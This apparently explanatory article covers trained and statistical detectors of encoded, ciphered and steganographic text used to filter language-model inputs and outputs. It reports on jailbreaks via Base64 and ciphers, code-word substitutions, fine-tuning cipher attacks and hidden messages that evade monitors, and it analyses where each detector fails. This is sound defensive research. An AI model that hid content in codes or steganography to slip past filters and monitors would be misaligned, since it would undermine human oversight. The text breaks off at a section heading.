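# Trained classifiers that recognize ciphered and obfuscated text

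## What encoded text is and what a detector must decide

A classifier for encoded text is a program that estimates whether a passage is in code. Such classifiers can form one layer of the filtering around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can write its answer in Base64 (a standard way of representing computer data with letters, digits and a few symbols), in a letter cipher, or in a code that the user makes up in the prompt, and the user can then decode it. A filter that looks for dangerous content receives only the coded version and cannot assess the content if it cannot read the code. An encoding classifier is trained on labeled examples to recognize coded text, and it flags that text without assessing its content.

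Filters that judge meaning can do very badly on encoded text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests in 19 reversible ways each and ran the results through two open content guards. The guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, are fairly small language models that label a request safe or unsafe. They blocked 98 and 99 of the requests in plain English, but none in Base64, hexadecimal, binary or Morse code. They also blocked none when the letters of each request were reversed, but still blocked 65 and 73 when only the word order was reversed, presumably because the words themselves survive. The test used requests to a model, so the exact numbers may not apply to a model's answers, but an output filter receives the same unreadable strings.

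### One sentence in nine forms

The table below gives a harmless sentence in plain English and in eight other forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | `Feed the cat at noon.` |
| Base64 | `RmVlZCB0aGUgY2F0IGF0IG5vb24u` |
| Hexadecimal | `46 65 65 64 20 74 68 65 20 63 61 74 20 61 74 20 6e 6f 6f 6e 2e` |
| Binary | `01000110 01100101 01100101 01100100 00100000 01110100 01101000 01100101 00100000 01100011 01100001 01110100 00100000 01100001 01110100 00100000 01101110 01101111 01101111 01101110 00101110` |
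| Caesar shift of 3 | `Ihhg wkh fdw dw qrrq.` |
| Random letter substitution | `Jqqb paq rmp mp syys.` |
| Reversed order | `.noon ta tac eht deeF` |
| Leetspeak | `F33d 7h3 c47 47 n00n.` |
| Hidden in first words | `Feed prices rose again this spring. The river stayed high until May. Cat owners love the new park. At dusk the herons come back. Noon is still the quiet hour.` |

An encoding scheme is any reversible rule for rewriting text so that it no longer reads as plain language. All the rows from Base64 to leetspeak are examples. Base64 takes the sentence's 21 bytes three at a time, splits each set of 24 bits into four groups of six, and replaces each group with a character from a fixed alphabet of 64, so 21 characters become 28. This process uses no secret. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), which standardizes the alphabet, warns that base encoding makes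 a password hard to recognize by eye but gives it no real confidentiality.

A cipher is an encoding scheme that depends on a key. The Caesar shift moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. In a random substitution, the key is a scrambled alphabet, such as `mxrbqjtazewgdsycvnkpfolhui`, whose letters stand for a to z in order. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) defines such a cipher as a permutation χ of a language's characters, applied to a string one character at a time: χ(c₁c₂…cₙ) = χ(c₁)χ(c₂)…χ(cₙ). Because χ is a permutation, its inverse recovers the original text exactly. A 26-letter alphabet has 26! permutations, about 4 × 10²⁶, of which only 25 are useful Caesar shifts.

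Obfuscation is the broader term for any change that hides meaning from a filter, including ciphers, symbols inserted between letters, and agreed word substitutions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A filter can decode Base64 without seeing the prompt, but it can't tell that "food flavorings" means reagents unless it knows what substitution the user and the model agreed on.

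Steganography hides a message inside text that still looks like ordinary language. In the last row of the table, for example, the first words of the sentences spell out the instruction about the cat. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* that steganography conceals the existence of a message, while cryptography conceals its content.

### Detecting, decoding and judging

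A filter given one of these strings could detect that the text is encoded, decode it to recover the original, or judge whether the original is harmful. A filter that can do one of these tasks cannot necessarily do the others.

The string `Jqqb paq rmp mp syys.` is plainly not English, and a program that knows only how often English uses q and y could flag it. But the ciphertext does not determine the message. Under a different key it decodes to "Weed the mat at noon", which fits the sixteen letters as well as the original message does. Longer texts allow fewer readings. A trained codebreaker can exploit this, but language models often cannot. Bafna and colleagues gave models step-by-step instructions for undoing their substitution cipher, and the models still failed. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the two general-purpose models their guards are derived from. One never recovered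 the request under 12 of the 19 rewritings, and the other never did under 14.

A decoder can also accept text that was never encoded. The word "noon" is valid Base64 because it has four characters, all from the Base64 alphabet. Decoding software will accept it and return three bytes that don't form readable text. So a filter cannot run the decoder on everything and treat any output as proof that the text was encoded.

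A guard model can also encode a prompt's harmful content internally and still label the prompt safe. One of the rewritings in the guard experiment inserts invisible zero-width characters between the letters. For about 8 of 100 such prompts on Llama Guard and 7 on WildGuard, Zhang and colleagues could detect the harmful content from the guard's internal activations with a simple classifier, but the guard returned "safe". This finding is correlational, so it shows that the information was present in the network but not whether the part that produces the verdict could have used it.

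An encoding classifier detects whether text is encoded, not whether it is harmful. It will flag the sentence about the cat, and it would flag a recipe for nerve gas in the same code for the same reason. Most Base64 has an innocent use, such as embedding images in web pages or sending e-mail attachments, so whoever runs the system still has to decide what to do with flagged text.

Developers also cannot count on a content guard to learn this skill by accident. Neither guard blocked any of the Base64 requests, while a guard that reacted to strange formatting would have blocked many of them without decoding them. Two guards are a small sample, but neither shows any sign of treating a cipher as suspicious in itself.

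### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To build a classifier, developers collect texts labeled 1 for encoded or 0 for ordinary. They fit the classifier on one part of the collection, the training set, and measure its performance on another, the test set. The classifier produces a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. Yan and colleagues write a detector as a function g(x) that equals 1 when f(x) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, where f(x) is the learned score for text x and τ is the threshold. Training determines f, and developers choose τ according to which mistakes they are willing to tolerate.

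In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid short messages in language models' answers using two steganographic methods. Rank coding restricts which of the eight most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can choose, so that each choice carries one bit. Synonym coding replaces a few words with near-synonyms. One detector then scored every text, using a threshold meant to flag about 1% of answers with no hidden message.

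| Text | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-coded message | 51 | 53 | 104 |
| Synonym-coded message | 1 | 103 | 104 |
| Clean answer | 1 | 103 | 104 |

The true positive rate is the share of positive examples that the detector flags. It is 51/104 (49%) for rank coding and 1/104 (1%) for synonym coding. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags, which is also 1/104. At this setting, the detector therefore does no better on synonym coding than flagging 1% of texts at random.

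Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. At a lower threshold, the same system broke up all 104 rank-coded messages and 72 of the synonym-coded ones, but it also rewrote 35 of the 104 clean answers.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (ties count half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Here the AUROC was 0.986 for rank coding and 0.725 for synonym coding. Despite the high AUROC for rank coding, the detector missed more than half of those messages at the strict threshold. Filters on live traffic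 use even stricter thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. A test with 104 clean texts cannot measure a rate that low, because one false alarm is about 1% of them.

A test set can also overstate a detector's performance if it overlaps with the training set in ways that are hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues trained their activation classifier on plain-English prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the same prompts. The best AUROC was 0.985. It fell to 0.845 when they tested only on prompts that were not in the training set in any form, because part of the original score came from recognizing encoded versions of the training prompts.

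### Four degrees of novelty

Testing a detector on new texts does not help much if they use the same codes as the training set, since an attacker can pick a different code. Careful evaluations therefore include held-out schemes, which the developers exclude from training. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this principle in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. It covers attacks in which a customer trains a provider's model further until it converses in a cipher. A scheme can be "unseen" in quite different senses, and a claim that a detector generalizes is hard to assess without knowing which is meant.

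The mildest case is a new key for a known cipher. With a shift of 7 the example becomes `Mllk aol jha ha uvvu.` Word lengths, spacing and the pattern of repeated letters are the same as with a shift of 3. The benchmark includes ciphers of this kind, which are alphabet permutations generated the same way from different random seeds.

The next case is a new cipher from a known family, a family being a group of schemes that share an operation, such as replacing each letter with a fixed symbol. The Polybius square replaces each letter with its row and column in a five-by-five grid, and turns the example into `21 15 15 14 / 44 23 15 / 13 11 44 / 11 44 / 33 34 34 33`. This is still letter substitution, but the output is numbers, which may have little in common with the scrambled letters a classifier was trained on. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of convention. Youstra and colleagues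 call both a keyed Polybius square and a scheme that writes letters as their ASCII codes substitution ciphers, but also list both among families that an earlier attack did not use.

A new family uses a different operation. Suppose a detector trained only on substitutions is given `.noon ta tac eht deeF`, a sentence written backwards. Reversal leaves the letter frequencies unchanged, so what the detector learned about unusual letters doesn't help.

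Finally, an attacker can compose known schemes. Base64 applied to the Caesar version gives `SWhoZyB3a2ggZmR3IGR3IHFycnEu`. A detector that knows Base64 should easily recognize this string, because the outer layer is ordinary Base64. A filter that decodes the Base64 and checks the result for meaning gets `Ihhg wkh fdw dw qrrq.`, which is still enciphered. Other compositions add nothing, since a shift of 3 followed by a shift of 4 is a shift of 7. The four degrees describe what the developers left out of training, and they are at best a rough guide to difficulty.

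Steganography goes further than all of these because its output looks like ordinary text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) makes the same distinction between illegible text that makes no attempt at concealment and text that passes for an innocent answer. Several of its schemes hide symbols in capitalization, line breaks or the length of the gaps between words. EndSpeak, a scheme in the benchmark of cipher attacks, writes harmless poetry with the secret message in the last word of each line.

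Detection also has a theoretical limit. Let P_c be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and P_s that of texts with hidden messages. The standard measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P_c‖P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log(P_c(x)/P_s(x)), summed over all texts x. When it is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no detector that works from the text alone can beat guessing, however much data it trains on. Schemes that achieve this exist in practice. Even when the distributions differ, classical detection needs a known distribution of normal text for comparison, and there may not be one for the reasoning of language models, as *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out.

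Schemes that reach zero divergence typically work by steering the model's random choice of each token, which someone typing prompts into a chatbot cannot do. More people can use cruder methods, but these carry less data. The synonym coding that almost entirely escaped detection at the strict threshold carried between one and four bits per answer, so sending the 168 bits of `Feed the cat at noon.` would take at least 42 answers.

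## Entropy, perplexity and other statistical signals

The simplest detectors of encoded text need almost no training. A program computes a single number from the text, such as a measure of how evenly the text uses its characters, and flags the text when the number falls outside the usual range for ordinary language. The best-known of these numbers are character entropy, the index of coincidence, perplexity, and the average number of characters per token. All except perplexity take very little computation. Many of the cases they miss can be worked out from their formulas without running an experiment.

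### Character entropy and the index of coincidence

Character entropy is the average information per character, in bits. If the i-th distinct character makes up a share pᵢ of the text, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A text that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. The entropy of a text with c distinct characters is highest, at log₂ c, when all of them are equally common. Strong encryption flattens character frequencies, so a common rule of thumb treats high entropy as a sign of encoding.

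The index of coincidence is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a text are the same. If the i-th character occurs nᵢ times in a text of N characters, then

IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The index of coincidence is about 0.067 for English text, counting only letters, because letters such as e and t are common. If all 26 letters were equally common, it would be 1/26, or about 0.038.

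The sentence `Feed the cat at noon.` has 21 characters: four spaces, three each of e and t, two each of a, n and o, and five characters that occur once. Its entropy is 3.27 bits. There are 21 × 20 = 420 ordered pairs of characters, of which 12 + 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 30 match, so the index of coincidence is 0.071. The table gives both numbers for all nine forms of the sentence, calculated without the spaces between the hexadecimal and binary codes. The "highest possible" entropy is the lower of the limits set by the string's length and the size of its alphabet.

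| Form | Characters | Entropy (bits) | Highest possible | Index of coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 21 | 3.27 | 4.39 | 0.071 |
| Caesar shift of 3 | 21 | 3.27 | 4.39 | 0.071 |
| Random letter substitution | 21 | 3.27 | 4.39 | 0.071 |
| Reversed order | 21 | 3.27 | 4.39 | 0.071 |
| Leetspeak | 21 | 3.27 | 4.39 | 0.071 |
| Base64 | 28 | 4.25 | 4.81 | 0.024 |
| Hexadecimal | 42 | 3.07 | 4.00 | 0.134 |
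| Binary | 168 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.506 |
| Hidden in first words | 158 | 4.25 | 6.57 | 0.068 |

### What character counts miss

Four of the encodings score exactly the same as plain English because both formulas use only the character counts. A letter substitution changes which character occurs three times but leaves the counts the same, and reversal changes only the order. This holds for texts of any length and for all 26! possible substitution keys. Leetspeak matches here because each replaced letter gets its own digit, but common versions write both i and l as 1, which slightly changes the counts in other sentences.

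Substitution and reversal also leave the entropy of longer character sequences unchanged. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models identify ciphers, includes a baseline that computes 25 to 30 statistics for each file, among them the entropies of sequences of two to five characters. Such features can help with many schemes, but a substitution turns every "th" into the same other pair, and reversal turns every "th" into "ht", so the counts of pairs and longer sequences stay the same.

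A detector needs outside information about the language to identify these changes. A comparison with English letter frequencies would expose the substitution but not the reversed sentence. Detecting the reversal requires letter-pair frequencies, which show that "th" is common in English and "ht" is rare.

A "high entropy" rule misses hexadecimal and binary because they use so few symbols. Hexadecimal uses 16, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character, and binary cannot exceed 1. (Counting the spaces between codes as an extra symbol raises these limits to 4.09 and 1.58.) A second rule for unusually low entropy would catch binary but not always hexadecimal, because well-encrypted data written in hexadecimal has an entropy of about 4 bits per character and an index of coincidence of about 1/16, or 0.0625, both close to the values for English. A check for text that contains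 only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f would catch it, but that rule is specific to one known scheme.

Dividing the entropy by its maximum for the characters that occur does not separate ciphertext from ordinary English in these examples. *A Matrix-Based Polyalphabetic Algorithm for Information Encoding and Decoding Using Number Sequences* (2026) uses this ratio to assess a new cipher, whose output has 158 distinct symbols and a measured entropy of 6.416 bits, or 87.8% of the 7.304-bit maximum. The paragraph that hides a message in its first words, which no counting method can distinguish from ordinary English, reaches 87%, and the plain sentence about the cat reaches 95%.

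Measured entropy also depends on length. A string of n characters has at most n distinct characters, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ n bits. A rule that flags anything above 5 bits therefore cannot flag any string of 32 characters or fewer, which is long enough to hold 24 characters of plain text in Base64. Lowering the threshold flags longer passages of ordinary prose, because they use more of the available characters. The Base64 version of the cat sentence and the much longer first-words paragraph both measure 4.25 bits, so no entropy threshold can separate them.

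The index of coincidence does separate these two texts, with values of 0.024 and 0.068. Its expected value does not depend on length, though a couple of chance repetitions can change the measured value considerably in a short string. It is the better of the two measures for spotting Base64, but neither can detect substitution or reversal.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time and assigns each token xₜ a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

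PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁))

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. A model's probabilities reflect the language in its training data, so enciphering or reversing words can change the perplexity even when it leaves the character counts unchanged.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two versions of a perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other, windowed perplexity, splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and flags the prompt if the perplexity of any chunk exceeds a threshold. Windows help because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 90 tokens of English with a perplexity of 20 and ten tokens of encoded text with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity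 of the whole prompt is only about 35, while that of a window covering the encoded text is 5,000.

Jain and colleagues tested two perplexity filters, one that scores the whole text and one that scores it in windows, on gibberish suffixes rather than ciphers. An optimization program attaches these 20-token suffixes to a harmful request to make a model comply. Each filter's threshold was the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests in plain English. Across five models, the filters stopped nearly every optimized suffix, but they also flagged many harmless instructions: 6.3% on average for the whole-text filter and 8.9% for the windowed one, with a worst case of 16%. Jain and colleagues considered that too many requests to drop, but thought high perplexity could still serve as a trigger for other defenses.

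When the attacker also optimized for low perplexity, some of the resulting suffixes almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% of them passed the windowed one.

Results on encoded text are mixed. *JBShield* (2025) compares several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A perplexity filter based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had an accuracy of 0.00 on Base64 prompts, which combined an encoded request with an English instruction, and 0.95 on requests translated into Zulu. Zulu is an ordinary language, so the filter would presumably also flag innocent questions from Zulu speakers.

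However, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for perplexity on Base64 prompts. The two results are compatible because encoded prompts can usually score higher than ordinary ones and still fall below a fixed threshold, especially if English words around the encoded text lower the average.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) set a perplexity filter's threshold at 106, which was meant to flag about 1% of safe prompts. The filter stopped 28.67% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts. These were split equally among ten attack types, including Base64, a Caesar cipher and Zulu. The result is consistent with the filter catching most of the prompts in these three types and few others, but it does not establish this.

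Some codes may also have low perplexity because they are repetitive. If a tokenizer splits a long binary string into single digits, a model that has picked up the pattern can give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, for a perplexity of 2. If the tokenizer groups the digits in threes, there are eight possible tokens and the corresponding perplexity is 8. A filter that flags only high-perplexity text could miss such a string even though it is obviously not English.

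Perplexity filters miss jailbreaks written in fluent text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited a windowed perplexity filter with 100 jailbreak prompts written in normal language, such as role-play scenarios. They tested the prompts on six models at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 successful jailbreaks. Because the records are repeated tests of the same 100 prompts, they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be. But the filter failed for a general reason. The prompts' perplexity was at or below the normal range, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most harmless requests.

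The audit did not include encoded text, but its result applies to any code that produces fluent sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same limit for instructions hidden in e-mails. Perplexity filtering worked very well against an attack that generates unreadable tokens but poorly against one that writes readable text.

Steganography can slightly change a text's perplexity-based score. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) tested this on passages from a novel that a Claude model had rewritten so that each sentence secretly encoded one of eight colors. It used the Binoculars score, which divides a text's log-perplexity by a baseline computed from two models' predictions. The 300 encoded texts averaged 1.65, compared with 1.34 for paraphrases of them. The difference is statistically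 clear (p < 0.000001), but it is only a quarter of the encoded texts' standard deviation of 1.23, so the score is weak evidence about any single text. The paraphrases also still carried part of the hidden message, since a decoder recovered 54.8% of their colors, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### Characters per token

A cheaper signal comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Their developers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, until they have a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 pieces. Common words end up as single tokens. An enciphered word is a rare sequence of letters, so the tokenizer has to build it from several short pieces. The signal is simply

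CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

and a low value suggests encoding. The model has to tokenize its input anyway, so the extra cost is close to zero.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) compares token counts for a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech before and after a Caesar shift of 3. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. It splits the shifted text, which is the same length, into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

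The full study used 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets. Each prompt was encoded in Base64, binary, leetspeak, a Caesar shift of 3, and reversed order, which made about 120,000 texts including the originals. For each of four tokenizers, the study used the best threshold and flagged every text below it.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other encoding | Accuracy on all texts |
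|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Accuracy on all texts is slightly inflated because five-sixths of the collection is encoded. A program that flagged everything would score 83%. Each tokenizer's accuracy is identical for Base64, binary, leetspeak and the Caesar shift, which suggests that the filter caught practically all of these texts and that its errors were on plain prompts. If each comparison used equal numbers of plain and encoded texts, the filter wrongly flagged about 0.4% of plain prompts with the Llama tokenizer, 0.8% with Qwen and GPT-4o, and 1.2% with Gemma. These rates are good for such a simple rule, but they are four to twelve times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for refusals of real conversations.

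The method also worked on very short prompts, down to about three tokens. An entropy rule could not do this, given its length limit.

Zychlinski and Kainan also computed perplexity on the same texts with three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the plain prompts from the encoded ones, but combining it with characters per token did. They show this in plots rather than error rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Larger models might also predict the texts differently.

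Averaging the ratio over a whole prompt can hide an encoded part, as it can with perplexity. Adding about 630 characters of similar English to the enciphered speech, roughly doubling its length, would lift the average above GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92. For such mixed texts, Zychlinski and Kainan propose computing the ratio over a sliding window of a few tokens. In their one example, which uses a five-token window, the ratio drops where the encoded part begins.

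They do not report how often the sliding window flags ordinary text, and false alarms could be a serious problem. The harmless phrase "I am up to it" has 13 characters and, if each word is one token, five tokens. Its ratio of 2.6 characters per token is below all four thresholds. A 128-token prompt contains 124 overlapping five-token windows, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. A developer could require several low windows in a row, but short encoded passages would then be easier to miss.

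### Limits of the characters-per-token filter

Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen their thresholds and measured accuracy on the same texts. This probably inflated the results very little, because they had many texts and only one number to fit for each tokenizer. The content of the texts matters more, because about 60% of the prompts come from two datasets, one about the video game *Dota 2* and the other about Science On a Sphere, a globe-shaped museum display. These prompts may not resemble the code, tables, serial numbers and pasted web pages that people give to a chatbot.

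Ordinary texts differ a lot in this ratio. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured it for ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, Python code, digits of π, emojis and random identifiers. For most tokenizers, the highest average was nearly ten times the lowest, with essays and code at the top and emojis at the bottom. Even on the same kind of text, tokenizers typically differed by 20 to 50%, so a threshold for one tokenizer may not work for another.

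Results from Roberts and colleagues also support the idea behind the filter. When they replaced more and more characters of an essay at random, the ratio fell along a roughly exponential curve. Light obfuscation, which alters only a few characters, may therefore not lower the ratio below a threshold.

Code may cause false positives in practice. *LoPace* (2026), a study of prompt compression, found that prompts with a lot of code usually had 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token. The lower end of that range falls below the thresholds for GPT-4o and Gemma. However, *LoPace* used an older OpenAI tokenizer, so its numbers are not directly comparable. The Python code that Roberts and colleagues tested also had one of the highest ratios of characters to tokens. A developer would have to measure the false positive rate on the code that users actually submit.

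The filter fails more plainly on Chinese and Arabic. A Chinese word may have only one or two characters, so even a token that covers a whole word gives a low ratio, and ordinary Chinese looks like encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan's repair is to run a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, whose vocabulary has few pieces for other scripts. It often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens that mean nothing on their own. They decode each token separately, add up the lengths of the results, and divide by the length of the original text:

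R = Σ length(decode(t)) / length(text)

For English, whether plain or encoded in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, the lengths of the decoded tokens add up to the original length, so R is 1. The Chinese greeting 你好吗 has three characters but becomes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so R is at least 2. The filter can then treat a text with R above 1 as a foreign script rather than as encoded English.

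This removes one kind of false alarm, but Zychlinski and Kainan do not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, because they know of no concrete evidence on how well such attacks work. If the repair exempts every text with R above 1, an attacker can also avoid the test by adding a single Chinese character to a Base64 string. Applying the check separately to each part of a text would make this harder.

The five encodings in the study all break up common letter sequences, which is what the ratio measures. Reversing the order of the words instead of the letters leaves each word intact, so the ratio should hardly change. It should also hardly change when a user and a model agree to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The paragraph with a message in its first words has 158 characters, 30 words and five periods. If each word and period is one token, that makes 4.5 characters per token, close to the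 4.8 of King's speech.

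## Building a training set and a classifier from encoded text

A trained classifier can use many signals at once, including ones that nobody thought to measure. What it learns depends on its training examples. Developers can generate as much encoded text as they need, because a short program can encode any sentence. Most of the work is choosing what to encode, how to label it, and which ordinary texts to include for comparison.

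Much of the published experience with training these classifiers comes from codebreaking research. A codebreaker has to identify the cipher before reading an unknown message, and several groups have trained classifiers to do this from the ciphertext alone. Most of their experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards, but anyone training an encoding classifier today faces the same data problems.

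### Making encoded examples

Building the training set starts with plain text. *A Massive Machine-Learning Approach For Classical Cipher Type Detection Using Feature Engineering* (Leierzopf, Kopal and colleagues, 2021) drew its text from 14 GB of English books from Project Gutenberg. For each example, the program read lines until it had enough text, removed the characters the cipher could not handle, enciphered the text with a random key, and stored the result with the cipher's name as its label. Books alone would be a poor source for a chatbot filter, which also has to read lists, tables and computer code. A developer would do better to start from real or simulated chatbot answers.

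The program then picks an encoding scheme and a fresh key. Some keys leave the text unchanged, such as a Caesar shift of 26 or, occasionally, a random reordering of a short sentence. Either would put plain English into the training set with the label "encoded". *CipherSniffer* (Artley and Mehdiyev, 2023) prevented this by redrawing any reordering that reproduced the original and by allowing only substitution keys in which no letter stands for itself.

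Their rule for substitution keys is stricter than it needs to be. Only about 37% of the 26! possible keys satisfy it, and it excludes keys that people often choose. A traditional way to make a key is to write a keyword and then the unused letters in alphabetical order, as in `mouseabcdfghijklnpqrtvwxyz`. Under this key e, v, w, x, y and z stand for themselves, and `Feed the cat at noon.` becomes `Aees rce umr mr jkkj.` The stricter rule would keep such a text out of the training set. Leierzopf and colleagues built their keys in the traditional way, but with random letters in place of dictionary words, so that their models could not simply memorize common keywords.

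The next choice is how much of each text to encode. A model that answers in code may well begin with a sentence of plain English, and a classifier whose positive examples are all fully encoded may miss an encoded passage inside an ordinary answer. The program should therefore encode only part of some texts and vary where that part begins and how long it is. Developers also have to decide how much encoded text makes an example positive, since one Base64 word in a programming tutorial probably should not count. If a phrase such as "Here is the encoded answer" appears only in positive examples, the classifier can learn to detect that phrase instead of the encoded text.

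### Label rules

A label rule decides which examples count as positive. The table shows how three possible rules treat the same four kinds of text.

| Text | Positive if encoded | Positive if harmful | Positive if either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, encoded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, encoded | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Labeling all encoded text as positive is the easiest rule to apply, because the program that generates each example can record whether it encoded the text. The resulting classifier also flags harmless encoded text.

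Under the harm rule, an encoded text keeps the label of its original. This avoids flagging harmless code, but only if the classifier can in effect decode. The mathematics of training shows what happens if it cannot. For each example, the classifier produces a score p between 0 and 1, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is the label, 1 or 0. Suppose that all texts in some cipher look alike to the classifier, and that a share q of them came from harmful originals. The average loss over these texts is lowest when p = q. If 90% of the enciphered training texts were harmful, the classifier will score everything in that cipher at about 0.9 and flag it all, just as if the developers had chosen the encoding rule. If only 10% were harmful, it will score everything at about 0.1 and miss it all at a threshold of 0.5. In either case a proportion in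 the training data has settled the matter, and the developers may never have thought about it.

Language models from 2024 could decode only a few schemes. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested seven of them on the same 501 texts in nine kinds of encryption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest overall, recovered 98% of the texts exactly from a Caesar shift of 3 and 92% from Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. It recovered none from Playfair, which replaces letters in pairs, or from Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a fixed group of five As and Bs and needs no key. Maskey and colleagues concluded that the models could decode only what was common in their training data, and *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports the same pattern. Current models are much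 stronger, but a filter that checks every message usually has to be smaller than the model it guards.

A classifier that relies on a language model's understanding has this limit too. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested harmful-intent detectors that read the internal activations of Llama 3.1. Their AUROC was about 0.6, close to guessing, on five ciphers they had not been trained on. The paper attributes this to Llama's inability to read the ciphers.

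Labeling a text positive if it is encoded or harmful lets one classifier detect both. But the operator cannot tell from a single score why the classifier flagged a text, and must use the same threshold for both kinds. With separate scores for encoding and harm, an operator could refuse a plain request for a nerve agent but only ask a user to rephrase a message in Base64.

### Ordinary text that looks encoded

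If the negative examples are all English prose, a classifier may learn to detect text that isn't English prose rather than text that is encoded. It will then flag many ordinary messages. The training set therefore needs negatives that resemble encoded text.

| Kind of text | Example | Easy to mistake for |
|---|---|---|
| Another language (Polish) | `Nakarm kota w południe.` | A letter substitution |
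| Source code (Python) | `s = re.sub(r"\s+", "", s)` | Inserted symbols |
| A hash (MD5, of an empty file) | `d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e` | Hexadecimal |
| A chemical structure (aspirin) | `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` | Base64 |
| A protein (one chain of insulin) | `GIVEQCCTSICSLYQLENYCN` | A letter cipher without spaces |

Most kinds of text that can be mistaken for encoded text have regularities that a classifier can learn from enough examples. The notation for chemical structures has matching brackets, and the digits that mark the two ends of a ring usually occur in pairs. Protein sequences normally use only 20 letters, leaving out B, J, O, U, X and Z. Recognizing these two kinds of text matters particularly for filters against chemical and biological weapons, because mistaking them for encoded text will mostly inconvenience chemists and biologists.

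Hashes are short fingerprints that programs compute from files, and they use the same 16 symbols as hexadecimal text. But English in hexadecimal has a pattern, because the two-symbol codes for lowercase letters all begin with 6 or 7. In the hexadecimal version of `Feed the cat at noon.`, 15 of the 21 pairs begin this way, compared with about one pair in eight in a hash. A classifier trained on both can tell them apart. It cannot separate a hash from well-encrypted data in hexadecimal, since both look random, so developers have to choose one label for all such strings or rely on the surrounding text.

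The codebreaking datasets contain almost none of these negatives. Leierzopf and colleagues used 55 ciphers and one class of plain English, and Artley and Mehdiyev used five ciphers and a class of lowercase news summaries. *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* (Dalton and Stamp, 2023) had no plaintext class, so its classifiers have to assign every text to some cipher machine. High accuracy in these studies is therefore weak evidence that the same classifier would rarely flag a Python script.

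### Shortcuts in the data

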